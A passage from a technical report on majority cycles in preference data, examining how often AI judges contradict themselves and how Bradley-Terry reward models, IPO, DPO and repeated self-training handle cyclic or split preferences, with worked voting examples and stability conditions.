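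*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports majority cycles in benchmark results. It treats language models as the options and measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, at least one set of three measures produced a majority cycle among three models. A subject counts if any of its many combinations of measures and models contains a cycle, so the result does not show that a typical combination is cyclic.

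Developers tend to see cycles as errors to fix. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels that are more common on subjective questions. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a reward model fitted to human judgments, its method corrects them or gives them less weight. Counting cycles in data cleaned this way would understate how often they occur in the original judgments, and the cleaning could remove majority cycles along with mistakes.

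PRISM, MultiPref and Community Alignment all contain judgments from many people and could be checked for majority cycles, but a published count for any of them is hard to find. How often such cycles occur among people who compare AI responses is therefore an open question, and evidence from other settings can only suggest an answer. The closest evidence may be from a Finnish crowdsourcing project described in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014), where 38 of 41 topics had a Condorcet winner among participants' ideas.

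### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Cycles are much easier to count in the choices of AI judges, because a judge can compare every pair cheaply. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, two public collections of AI responses. They looked for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, and they varied the order of the responses to limit position bias. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) ran a similar test on long answers to questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare every pair in sets of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and counted the sets that contained a cycle.

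| Responses | Judge | Rate of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Long-form answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Long-form answers | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Long-form answers | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| RewardBench 2, sets of four | GPT-5.2 | 5.0% |
| RewardBench 2, sets of four | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% |

The rates are similar but have different baselines. Coin flips would produce cycles in 62.5 percent of the sets of four, so 5 to 8 percent is very low. *LFQA-HP-1M* sets aside triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, because the third comparison then can't create a cycle. If its rates cover only the remaining triples, coin flips would produce cycles in half of them. All of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

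A little noise is enough to explain such figures. If each UltraFeedback sample is a single triple, independent mistakes in 8 to 12 percent of comparisons would produce the two Llama rates. If we ignore ties, mistakes in 2 to 3 percent of comparisons would be enough in the sets of four.

The judges make far more errors than that, so many of their errors must be consistent with each other. With one set of instructions, the model Qwen3-32B disagreed with RewardBench 2's preferred answer in about 14 percent of the comparisons it decided. Independent errors at a 14 percent rate would have produced cycles in about a third of its sets, but only 6.7 percent contained one. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge can often be wrong without producing cycles, for example by always favoring longer answers.

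The instructions also affect the rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four different prompts, and the share of sets with a cycle ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. The prompt with the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, 77 percent compared with 86 percent for the prompt with the most. The researchers attribute this to ties, because a model that declares more ties leaves fewer wins to form a cycle but also gets fewer comparisons right.

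Judges seldom declare ties on their own. Tripathi and colleagues had four models judge pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style. The models called a tie in 2 to 7 percent of pairwise comparisons, but when they rated each response separately, they gave both the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time. Asking for a winner can therefore create a preference between responses that the judge would otherwise score equally.

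### The case that cycles are mostly noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the cycles they found come from random errors. They assume that the responses have a true ranking and that each judgment is independently and equally likely to be wrong. Under this assumption, wrong judgments appear in more cycles than right ones, so a program can find many of them by looking for comparisons that conflict with the overall ranking. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85 percent of the comparisons their method removed were wrong, compared with 20 percent of all comparisons.

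But those simulations all start from a true ranking, so any cycles in them come from errors. They show that the method finds errors in that case, but they can't show that errors cause the cycles in a judge's actual choices.

The training results are slightly more informative. A model scored 52.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, when trained without the conflicting comparisons, 51.6 percent when trained with them, and 51.0 percent when they were reversed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge was uncertain about these pairs rather than firmly mistaken. But the differences are close to the variation between training runs, which is about one percentage point. An improvement also wouldn't prove that the cycles were noise, because removing real cycles might have made training easier too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that responses can be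 better in different ways and produce real intransitivity, in which case their method may discard valid preferences.

### Several consistent rankings inside one model

Asking a judge the same question many times is a more direct test, because random errors average out. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The four tasks, each with 50 items, were to choose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

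If a model has one ranking plus independent random noise, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models' choices departed from this rule and compared the result with simulated data from a single noisy ranking. For nearly every model and task, the departure was larger than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of presentation were held fixed.

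This does not mean that nearly every model had cycles. If a model picked A over C only 60 percent of the time in the example above, it would break the rule, but A would still beat both B and C. But some violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

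Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and use a different one each time it answers. The shares of its answers then work like shares of a vote. If a model used each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time, it would pick x over y two thirds of the time when asked to compare them, and likewise y over z and z over x. Its contradictions would then have the same mathematical structure as a committee's, and asking it more often would make the cycle clearer.

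To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings and used it to predict held-out comparisons. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. In the best fit for human answers to the moral dilemmas, 59 percent of comparisons followed a ranking that mostly favored sparing children and pregnant women, 26 percent followed one that favored sparing doctors and executives, and 15 percent followed a third ranking.

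Competing values can't be the whole explanation, because the models also broke the rule on questions with a correct answer. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 3rd in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one. About 14 percent of the triples that included Denver violated the rule, compared with an average of 6 percent. This pattern reflects a persistent confusion about one city rather than random noise or a conflict of values.

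The mixture doesn't explain every case either. Gemma 3 12B broke the rule on jokes, cities and half-lives, yet the fit found only one ranking on each of these tasks. Large estimates of the number of rankings are also uncertain. On artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, and its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on the moral dilemmas was 4.9. Chawla and colleagues note that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by other means, such as examining the models' internal activity.

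In their human data, 54 of the 60 types of pedestrian in the moral dilemmas formed a single block in which a chain of preferences leads from any type to any other. The block would be a huge majority cycle if every link in the chain were a majority win, but the paper does not specify whether they were, so the block is not evidence of one. They selected the block so that they could fit Bradley-Terry scores, and for that purpose it is enough that at least one person chose the first type in each link over the second.

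### Models with a cyclic component

Some researchers design preference models that can represent cycles. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model represents each response as a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow in a plane, and the preference between two responses depends on the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart can form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same margin.

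Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine these arrows with an ordinary reward score. They argue that human preferences have both a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that a model should represent them separately. They tested their model on artificial preferences in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle, and it learned the pattern faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. The result shows that their model can represent a cycle, but because the preferences were artificial, it doesn't show that people's preferences contain one.

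On real data the gains were small. They trained the models on a public set of preferences and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Preference model | Accuracy based on Gemma 2B | Accuracy based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Combined model, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The General Preference Model can represent cycles, but it did little or no better than Bradley-Terry, which can't. The combined model led by about one percentage point, but that lead may not come from cycles, because the model has more ways to fit the data. Huang and colleagues' theory requires the arrows to average out to zero, but they found that the arrows did not. They acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may contain some of the ordinary ranking.

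Their theory shows that any set of preferences can be divided into a transitive and a cyclic part, but the cyclic part can be nonzero even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C by the same margin, 73 percent, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 1. The order is clearly A, B, C, and the scores that best match the three differences are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. These scores understate A's lead over B and B's lead over C by 1/3 each, and overstate A's lead over C by 1/3. The errors form a small loop, although the majority preferences don't. Random noise in the labels would leave such loops too.

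### What happens as responses multiply

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that when three or more raters rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Three raters can each rank three responses in six ways, which gives 216 combinations, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, a given triple is cyclic with probability 1/18, or about 6 percent. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, and the chance that at least one is cyclic is 44 percent. With 300 responses and 100 triples, it is 99.7 percent. The exact probabilities are higher because the calculation ignores overlapping triples.

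Real raters don't rank at random, and Liu, Long and colleagues extend the result to a less extreme assumption. Each response has a positive weight, and each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response, with heavier responses tending to come first. The weights must stay between two fixed limits. If the limits are 1 and 10, each rater has at least a 1 in 11 chance of preferring the worst response to the best, and a majority of a three-rater panel does so about 2 percent of the time. With enough responses, such reversals are almost certain to form a cycle.

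They conclude that reward models are very likely to misrepresent human preferences. The assumption doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In a large population that follows these weights, the share of raters who prefer one response to another depends only on the two responses' weights, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The response with the greater weight always wins a majority, so there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel to compare more and more responses, and they disappear as the panel grows while the list of responses stays fixed. The result is a good reason to expect cycles in data from a few raters, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences are cyclic.

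The theorem's assumption also leaves out the structure of real preferences. Raters who share a view about what makes a good answer will disagree much less than independent random draws would. Raters from a few distinct camps may instead produce a cycle that adding raters won't remove, as Condorcet's three groups do.

### Where the cycles are

A single cycle among hundreds of responses may not affect the outcome. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second with 51 percent, the second beats the third with 51 percent, and the third beats the first with 54 percent. But the fourth beats all three, with 53, 52 and 51 percent, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

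They also estimate the chance that a Condorcet winner like this exists. Under their random-ranking assumptions, that chance falls toward zero as the number of responses grows, but more slowly than the chance of having no cycle. With three raters, it is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely.

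None of the measurements of AI judges shows whether cycles occur among the best responses or only among mediocre ones. Each set of four responses in RewardBench 2 has one good response and three worse ones, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues count cycles the same way whether or not they include the good one.

The position of a cycle can matter much more than the number of cyclic triples. Suppose 50 responses are ranked so that each beats every response below it, except that the last beats the first. Only 48 of the 19,600 triples are cyclic, about 0.25 percent. Yet a chain of majority votes can lead from any response to any other. To get from the 10th response to the 30th, an agenda setter can replace the 10th with the 1st, the 1st with the 50th, and the 50th with the 30th, winning a majority each time. If only one person labeled each pair, a single careless answer could create this cycle, and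 no one could detect the mistake from the labels alone.

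## What a reward model does with a majority cycle

Scores can't form a cycle, so any scores for the four options must contradict at least one of the majority wins in their cycle.

### From majority wins to average wins

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means adjusting the scores until no small change reduces the loss. Raising the score of one response reduces the loss on the comparisons it won and increases the loss on those it lost. The two effects balance when the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

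average over opponents j of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = average over opponents j of the share who prefer i to j

If all responses face the same opponents, the left side depends only on r(i) and increases with it, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

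In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF and pointed out that it matches the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Adding up the points across voters gives the same order as averaging the win rates. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The proof also adds a small penalty on large scores, because a response that wins every comparison would otherwise have no best finite score.

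For the four-option legislature, the results are:

| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Points from voter 3 | Borda count | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 67% | 0.53 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 0.17 |
| x | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 44% | −0.17 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 33% | −0.53 |

Option w, which a chairperson could install with three votes, now comes last. The chairperson's path used the majority wins of y over z, x over y, and w over x, and the scores reverse all three. In each case two thirds of the voters prefer the first option, but the scores predict that about 41 percent do. The scores predict the correct winner in the other three contests.

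If the reference model gives all four options equally often and β = 1, training raises z to 39 percent and lowers w to 14 percent. With β = 0.1, it raises z to 97 percent.

In Condorcet's original three-way cycle, each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. Each option's average win rate is therefore 50 percent, so the reward model gives all three the same score and training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

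### What the average leaves out

Averaging can produce a ranking that contradicts a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose twelve raters compare responses a, b and c. Six rank them a, b, c; five rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them a, c, b. Response a is the first choice of seven raters and beats each of the others 7–5, so it is the Condorcet winner. But b beats c 11–1, which raises b's Borda count to 16, compared with 14 for a and 6 for c, so the reward model ranks b first.

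This isn't necessarily a mistake, since five raters put a last and only one puts b last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support. They also report the classic criticism that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US program for low-income students. A few need that information badly. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the minority loses far more than the majority gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the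 average strength of preference from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also studied a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested whether a reward model scored a safe response higher than one that gave in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get harmful content out of a model. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful response higher for 52 percent of the prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so for 4 percent. The two standards work like two camps of voters, and the reward model trained on both fell between them, at 25 percent.

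Averaging also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the four-option legislature, voter 2 ranks the options x, y, z, w, and the Borda count selects z. If voter 2 instead reports y, x, w, z, then y wins with 6 points, against 5 for z, 4 for w and 3 for x. Voter 2 prefers y to z and so gains by misreporting. But to do this, a rater needs some knowledge of how the others will choose, which raters seldom have.

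### Choosing the opponents

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. In the examples so far, every response was compared with every other equally often, but developers usually draw responses from a model that produces some much more often than others. The sampling distribution is the probability of drawing each response.

The effect is easiest to see in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. It maximizes the model policy's average win rate against sampled opponents, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the exact solution. If μ(j) is the probability of sampling response j, then

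score(i) = sum over all j of μ(j) × (share who prefer i to j)

new probability of i = reference probability of i × exp(score(i) / β), rescaled to add up to 1

A response counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself. Developers don't need to know the win rates in advance, because IPO trains on the recorded choices. For each choice, it calculates how much training has changed each response's log probability, and subtracts the rejected response's change from the chosen one's. It then penalizes the squared distance between this difference and a fixed target of 1/(2β). When raters disagree about a pair, their choices set opposite targets, and the total squared error is smallest when the difference equals the average of the targets across all the choices.

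The next table shows the IPO scores for the four options. "Mostly w" means that 85 percent of the sampled responses are w and each of the other three options makes up 5 percent.

| Sampling | Score of w | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 37.5% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 62.5% | z |
| Mostly w | 47.5% | 35.8% | 64.2% | 92.5% | z |
| Mostly x | 60.8% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 65.8% | z |
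| Mostly y | 34.2% | 62.5% | 50.8% | 39.2% | x |
| Mostly z | 7.5% | 35.8% | 64.2% | 52.5% | y |

Nobody's preferences change from one row to the next, but whoever sets the sampling distribution can still put x, y or z first, much as a chairperson can by choosing the order of votes. The first two steps match the chairperson's path, since sampling mostly z puts y first and sampling mostly y puts x first. At the third step, w would replace x in a committee, but sampling mostly x puts z first. Both z and w win two thirds of their comparisons with x, so their ranking depends on the few comparisons with other opponents, where z does better.

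Developers can change the sampling distribution without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies affects the scores. With even sampling, four interchangeable versions of y are enough to put x ahead of both y and z. One remedy, from Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbors, which requires someone to decide how to measure closeness.

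### Sampling when there is a Condorcet winner

Sampling matters even without a cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences. The twelve raters reproduce the paper's counterexample for even sampling, in which b scores 61 percent and a, the Condorcet winner, scores 56 percent. The same construction works for any distribution that gives every response some chance of being sampled. The Condorcet winner wins all its contests narrowly, while a rival beats some third response by so much that the rival's average is higher.

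If there is a Condorcet winner and the developer can adapt the sampling distribution to the preferences, some distribution always gives that response the highest score. The paper's solution is to sample mostly the Condorcet winner. It wins half of its comparisons with its own copies, while every other response wins less than half of its comparisons with it. If 90 percent of the samples are a, its score is 51 percent and b's is 45 percent. The developer has to know or estimate which response is the Condorcet winner, although the paper suggests that a well-trained model may already produce better responses more often. When there is no Condorcet winner, some distribution still places every member of the top cycle above everything outside it. This doesn't help in the four-option legislature, where the top cycle contains all four options.

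Conversely, the sampler can lower the best response's rank. Suppose response 1 beats every other response by a tiny margin, and each of the others beats every response numbered after it almost unanimously. If the sampler mostly draws response 4, the reward model ranks responses 2 and 3 above response 1, because they beat response 4 by much more. The paper proves that in a case like this, choosing the right sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last.

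None of this can happen if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that Chawla and colleagues used to test AI judges. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every opponent as a lower-ranked one, so every sampling distribution gives the same order. Sampling can still change the size of the gaps. Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer g to h, 99 percent prefer g to any poor response, and 97 percent prefer h to any poor response. If 90 percent of the samples are poor responses and the rest are split evenly between g and h, g's average win rate is about 4 percentage points higher than h's. If only 10 percent are poor responses, the gap is about 21 points. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training would make g about 1.5 times as likely as h in the first case and about 8 times as likely in the second.

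### What no choice of opponents can do

Option z is ahead of option w in every row of the four-option table. The explanation is this report's own argument, which extends the paper's reasoning about strong stochastic transitivity to a single pair of options.

Suppose every rater prefers z to w and has transitive preferences. Now compare how the two options do against each possible opponent:

- Against any third option, z's share is at least as large as w's, by the same reasoning as for covering.
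- Against w, z wins every comparison, while w counts as winning half against itself.
- Against z, z counts as winning half, while w wins none.

Since z does at least as well as w against every opponent, it also does at least as well on any weighted average of them, so w cannot rank above z under any sampling distribution. The lead of z over w is at least half the combined probability of sampling z or w, so the two can tie only if the developer never samples either. In the four-option legislature, z and w do equally well against both x and y, so the lead is exactly half that probability. For example, if the developer samples mostly y, with z and w together making up 10 percent of the samples, z leads by 5 points.

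When developers replace the individual votes on each pair with a single majority label, covering is enough for the same result. If z covers w, z beats w and everything that w beats, so z's label against each opponent is at least as good as w's. This guarantee fails when developers keep the individual votes. Among the twelve raters' responses, the Condorcet winner a covers b, but b does so much better than a against c that b ranks first when all pairs are sampled equally often.

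The argument extends from IPO to Bradley-Terry fitting. Halpern and colleagues show that when developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the balance condition holds with that distribution's weights. The Bradley-Terry scores then put the responses in the same order as IPO does, provided that finite scores minimize the loss. If no finite scores do, adding a penalty on large scores preserves the order, as long as the penalty weights each response by its sampling probability.

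The final probabilities depend on the reference model as well as the scores, so they may not follow the order of the scores. If the reference model produces w a hundred times as often as z, IPO with β = 1 leaves w far ahead. IPO scores differ by at most 1, so training can change the ratio by a factor of at most about 2.7. Developers who want to rule out w would need a smaller β or a different reference model.

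The argument also covers only one round of training, because later rounds may change the opponents.

### Choosing the pairs

A developer can get around this limit by choosing pairs directly instead of drawing both responses from one distribution. Suppose the dataset for the four-option legislature contains only the three contests on the chairperson's path: y against z, x against y, and w against x. Two thirds of the raters prefer the first option in each pair. A Bradley-Terry model can fit these shares perfectly by scoring y 0.69 above z, x 0.69 above y, and w 0.69 above x. Option w then scores 2.08 above z, so the model predicts that 89 percent of raters would prefer w to z, though none would.

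The dataset plays the same role as the chairperson's agenda. It compares w only with x, which makes w look good, and z only with y, which makes z look bad. It leaves out the comparison between w and z, in which everyone prefers z. Adding that comparison can correct the order, but if it appears less than a third as often as each of the others, w still scores higher than z.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which examines rankings of AI models based on pairwise votes, has a result with the same condition. It proves that Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count when every pair is compared equally often, and notes that this may fail otherwise. Drawing both responses independently from one distribution gives every response the same mix of opponents, which is enough for the dominance argument even if some pairs come up more often than others.

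### When responses share a formula

The second assumption is that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models can't adjust every score separately, because they have to calculate scores for responses no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of features and score it with a weighted sum. They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it.

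Their example has six responses, but four are enough. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, measured relative to response s. Two thirds of the raters like both and give accuracy twice the weight of length. The other third only want short answers. If every rater judges every pair, the best linear fit gives length a weight of 0.33 and accuracy a weight of 0.21:

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to two thirds of raters | Value to one third of raters | Fitted score |
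|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Response t is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than s, so everyone prefers it, but its score is lower. The other five pairs involve large differences in length, on which the raters disagree, and largely determine the two weights. Since s and t are almost identical, getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss.

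The error here is tiny, but the reward model applies the same weights to responses outside the data. A new response that is 3 units shorter and 3 units more accurate than s would be better for every rater, but the model would give it a score of −0.36.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on score differences. If the raters never disagreed, larger weights would keep reducing the loss. Disagreement penalizes large score differences, so the fit has to favor the comparisons where a difference reduces the loss most. These tend to be common comparisons and those with large feature differences, and the fit can fail to respect a unanimous comparison as a result. In the dominance argument, by contrast, changing z's score doesn't force a change in any other response's score.

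A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the fitted reward can still contradict unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also showed that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences in an idealized setting where the feature differences between compared options all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. Even then, it can contradict majorities. The person who selects the comparisons therefore has another way to influence the reward, because the mix of feature differences helps determine its weights.

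Majority labels don't remove the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that linear fitting on majority labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever there is one and a linear reward can express it. But they also prove that no method that uses only the majority relation and produces a linear reward can always respect unanimous preferences, because a linear reward must sometimes reverse a majority win, and you can't tell from the majority relation which wins are unanimous. Their own method therefore uses unanimous preferences as well as the majority relation. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each position it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

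Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, loosen the linear restriction by adding a separate adjustment to each response's linear score. The adjusted scores can respect every unanimous preference and, when there is no cycle, every majority preference. The adjustments can't score new responses, so they also designed a fit that reduces the errors of the linear part alone. On a dataset of real preferences, this fit contradicted majority or unanimous preferences 16 percent less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

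These results show that the failure is possible, but not that it is common in deployed reward models. Developers usually train the features along with the final weights, which gives a large network much more freedom than a linear formula with fixed features. The network may be able to score each response in its training data almost independently of the others, but its scores for new responses still depend on shared weights.

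### The case that practical training respects majorities

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can ignore a Condorcet winner. They attribute this to the usual practice of collecting one label per comparison. If every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, each recorded win rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many comparisons it wins. A response that wins all its comparisons therefore ranks first. If the labels form a complete ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

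The result concerns the labels, which may not match what most raters want. Suppose three different raters, chosen at random from the group of twelve, each label one pair of a, b and c. Then a wins both of its comparisons 34 percent of the time, b 38 percent, and c about 3 percent. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. The reward model is therefore more likely to rank b first than a, although a is the Condorcet winner. If one rater labels all three pairs consistently, a comes first 58 percent of the time, but the reward model then reflects one person's ranking.

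Training on many prompts may also restore the averages. If a reward model treats similar responses to similar prompts alike, single labels from different raters combine much like several votes on one pair.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, even under their assumption, the scores can contradict the only label for a pair. For example, three responses whose labels form a cycle all get equal scores. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majority preference "largely incidental" because it depends on developers being unwilling to pay for more labels.

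They recommend that developers who do collect several labels per pair replace them with one majority label before fitting. With even sampling, this ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the twelve-rater example, response a then comes first with two wins. With free scores, the Condorcet winner also stays first under every sampling distribution that gives each response some chance of being sampled, because it covers every other response.

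When majority preferences form a cycle, the developer can still change which option the reward model ranks first by changing how often each option is sampled. In the four-option legislature, y and z tie for first under even sampling with two wins each, and x and w have one each. Sampling mostly z puts y first, sampling mostly y puts x first, and sampling mostly x puts z first. No sampling distribution puts w above z.

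## What happens when training is repeated on its own outputs

In the four-option legislature, the option that ranks first depends on which one the developer samples most, so repeated training can change the top option from round to round. If one round makes y the model's most common response, y also becomes the most common opponent in the next round, which favors x. Of the training methods described so far, repeated training on the model's own outputs most resembles a series of votes.

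### The update rule

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this process for IPO, which scores each response by its average win rate against sampled opponents. Two settings control how much of the current model goes into the next round. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current model, and the rest comes from a fixed source, such as an older model. The reference model is also a blend, with weight α on the current model and 1 − α on a fixed original. The third setting is the update strength b, which equals 1/β, where β is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. (The paper writes β for what is b here.) Each round has three steps:

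sampling probability of j = λ × current probability of j + (1 − λ) × fixed source's probability of j

reference probability of i = (current probability of i)^α × (original probability of i)^(1 − α), rescaled to add up to 1

new probability of i = reference probability of i × exp(b × score of i), rescaled to add up to 1

The last step is the one-round formula from before, and the first two feed the model back into it. If λ and α are both 0, there is no feedback, so every round gives the same result as the first. If λ = 1, raters see only the current model's responses. If α = 1, the penalty discourages moving away from the latest model but not from the original one. It then limits each step but not the total distance, like a cap on the length of each jump in a committee.

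The value of α therefore determines how far repeated training can move the model. With b = 1 and α = 0, many rounds can change the original ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most about 2.7, the same limit as for one round. With α = 0.9, each round keeps nine tenths of the previous change (on a logarithmic scale) and adds to it, so the limit is exp(b/(1 − α)), or about 22,000. With α = 1, there is no limit.

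### Why a cycle can prevent training from settling

Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with a share of 1/2 + a. For Condorcet's three equal groups, the margin a is 1/6. Suppose also that the original model and the fixed source give all three options equally often. Training does not change a model that does the same, because each option wins half of its comparisons on average. A real model's probabilities are never exactly equal, so the outcome depends on whether small differences shrink or grow.

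If x becomes slightly too common, its own score doesn't change, because x beats one rival by as much as it loses to the other. The score of z rises because z beats x, and the score of y falls because y loses to x. So the update doesn't push x back down. It raises z at the expense of y. If we draw the possible mixtures as points in a plane, with the equal mixture in the center, this push is always at right angles to the line from the center to the current point. Meanwhile, the original model's part in the reference shrinks the old displacement to α times its length. Pythagoras's theorem then gives, for small displacements,

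(new distance)² = (α² + (a × b × λ)² / 3) × (old distance)²

If the factor in brackets is greater than 1, the model moves outward as it circles the center. The paper proves that training then keeps oscillating and never settles.

With a = 1/6, α = 0.9 and λ = 1, the factor exceeds 1 when b is above about 4.5, that is, when β is below about 0.22. With b = 5, a small displacement grows by about 2 percent per round and circles the center about once every 13 rounds.

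The paper also proves a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point. For this cycle, the condition is α + (√3/2) × a × b × λ < 1, which with the same settings holds when b is below about 0.69. When b is between 0.69 and 4.5, small displacements die out, but the theorem doesn't rule out lasting oscillations after a large one.

The next table gives the limits for other values of α, still with a = 1/6 and λ = 1. It also includes DPO, for which the paper derives a similar condition.

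| α | IPO always converges if b is below | IPO is unstable if b is above | DPO is unstable if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 10.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 9.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 4.53 | 1.13 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 | 0 |

DPO becomes unstable at a quarter of the update strength at which training on average win rates does, because near an even split its scores change about four times as much as those win rates. The penalty of β = 0.1 in earlier examples corresponds to b = 10, which makes DPO unstable in every row. Drawing half of the samples from the fixed source doubles all the limits, because only the product of b and λ matters.

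### Why a fully self-referencing loop never settles

When α = 1, nothing shrinks the old displacement, so the factor is 1 + (abλ)²/3, which is above 1 for any positive b and λ. A weaker update slows the outward movement but doesn't stop it. With b = 1 and λ = 1, the displacement grows by about half a percent per round.

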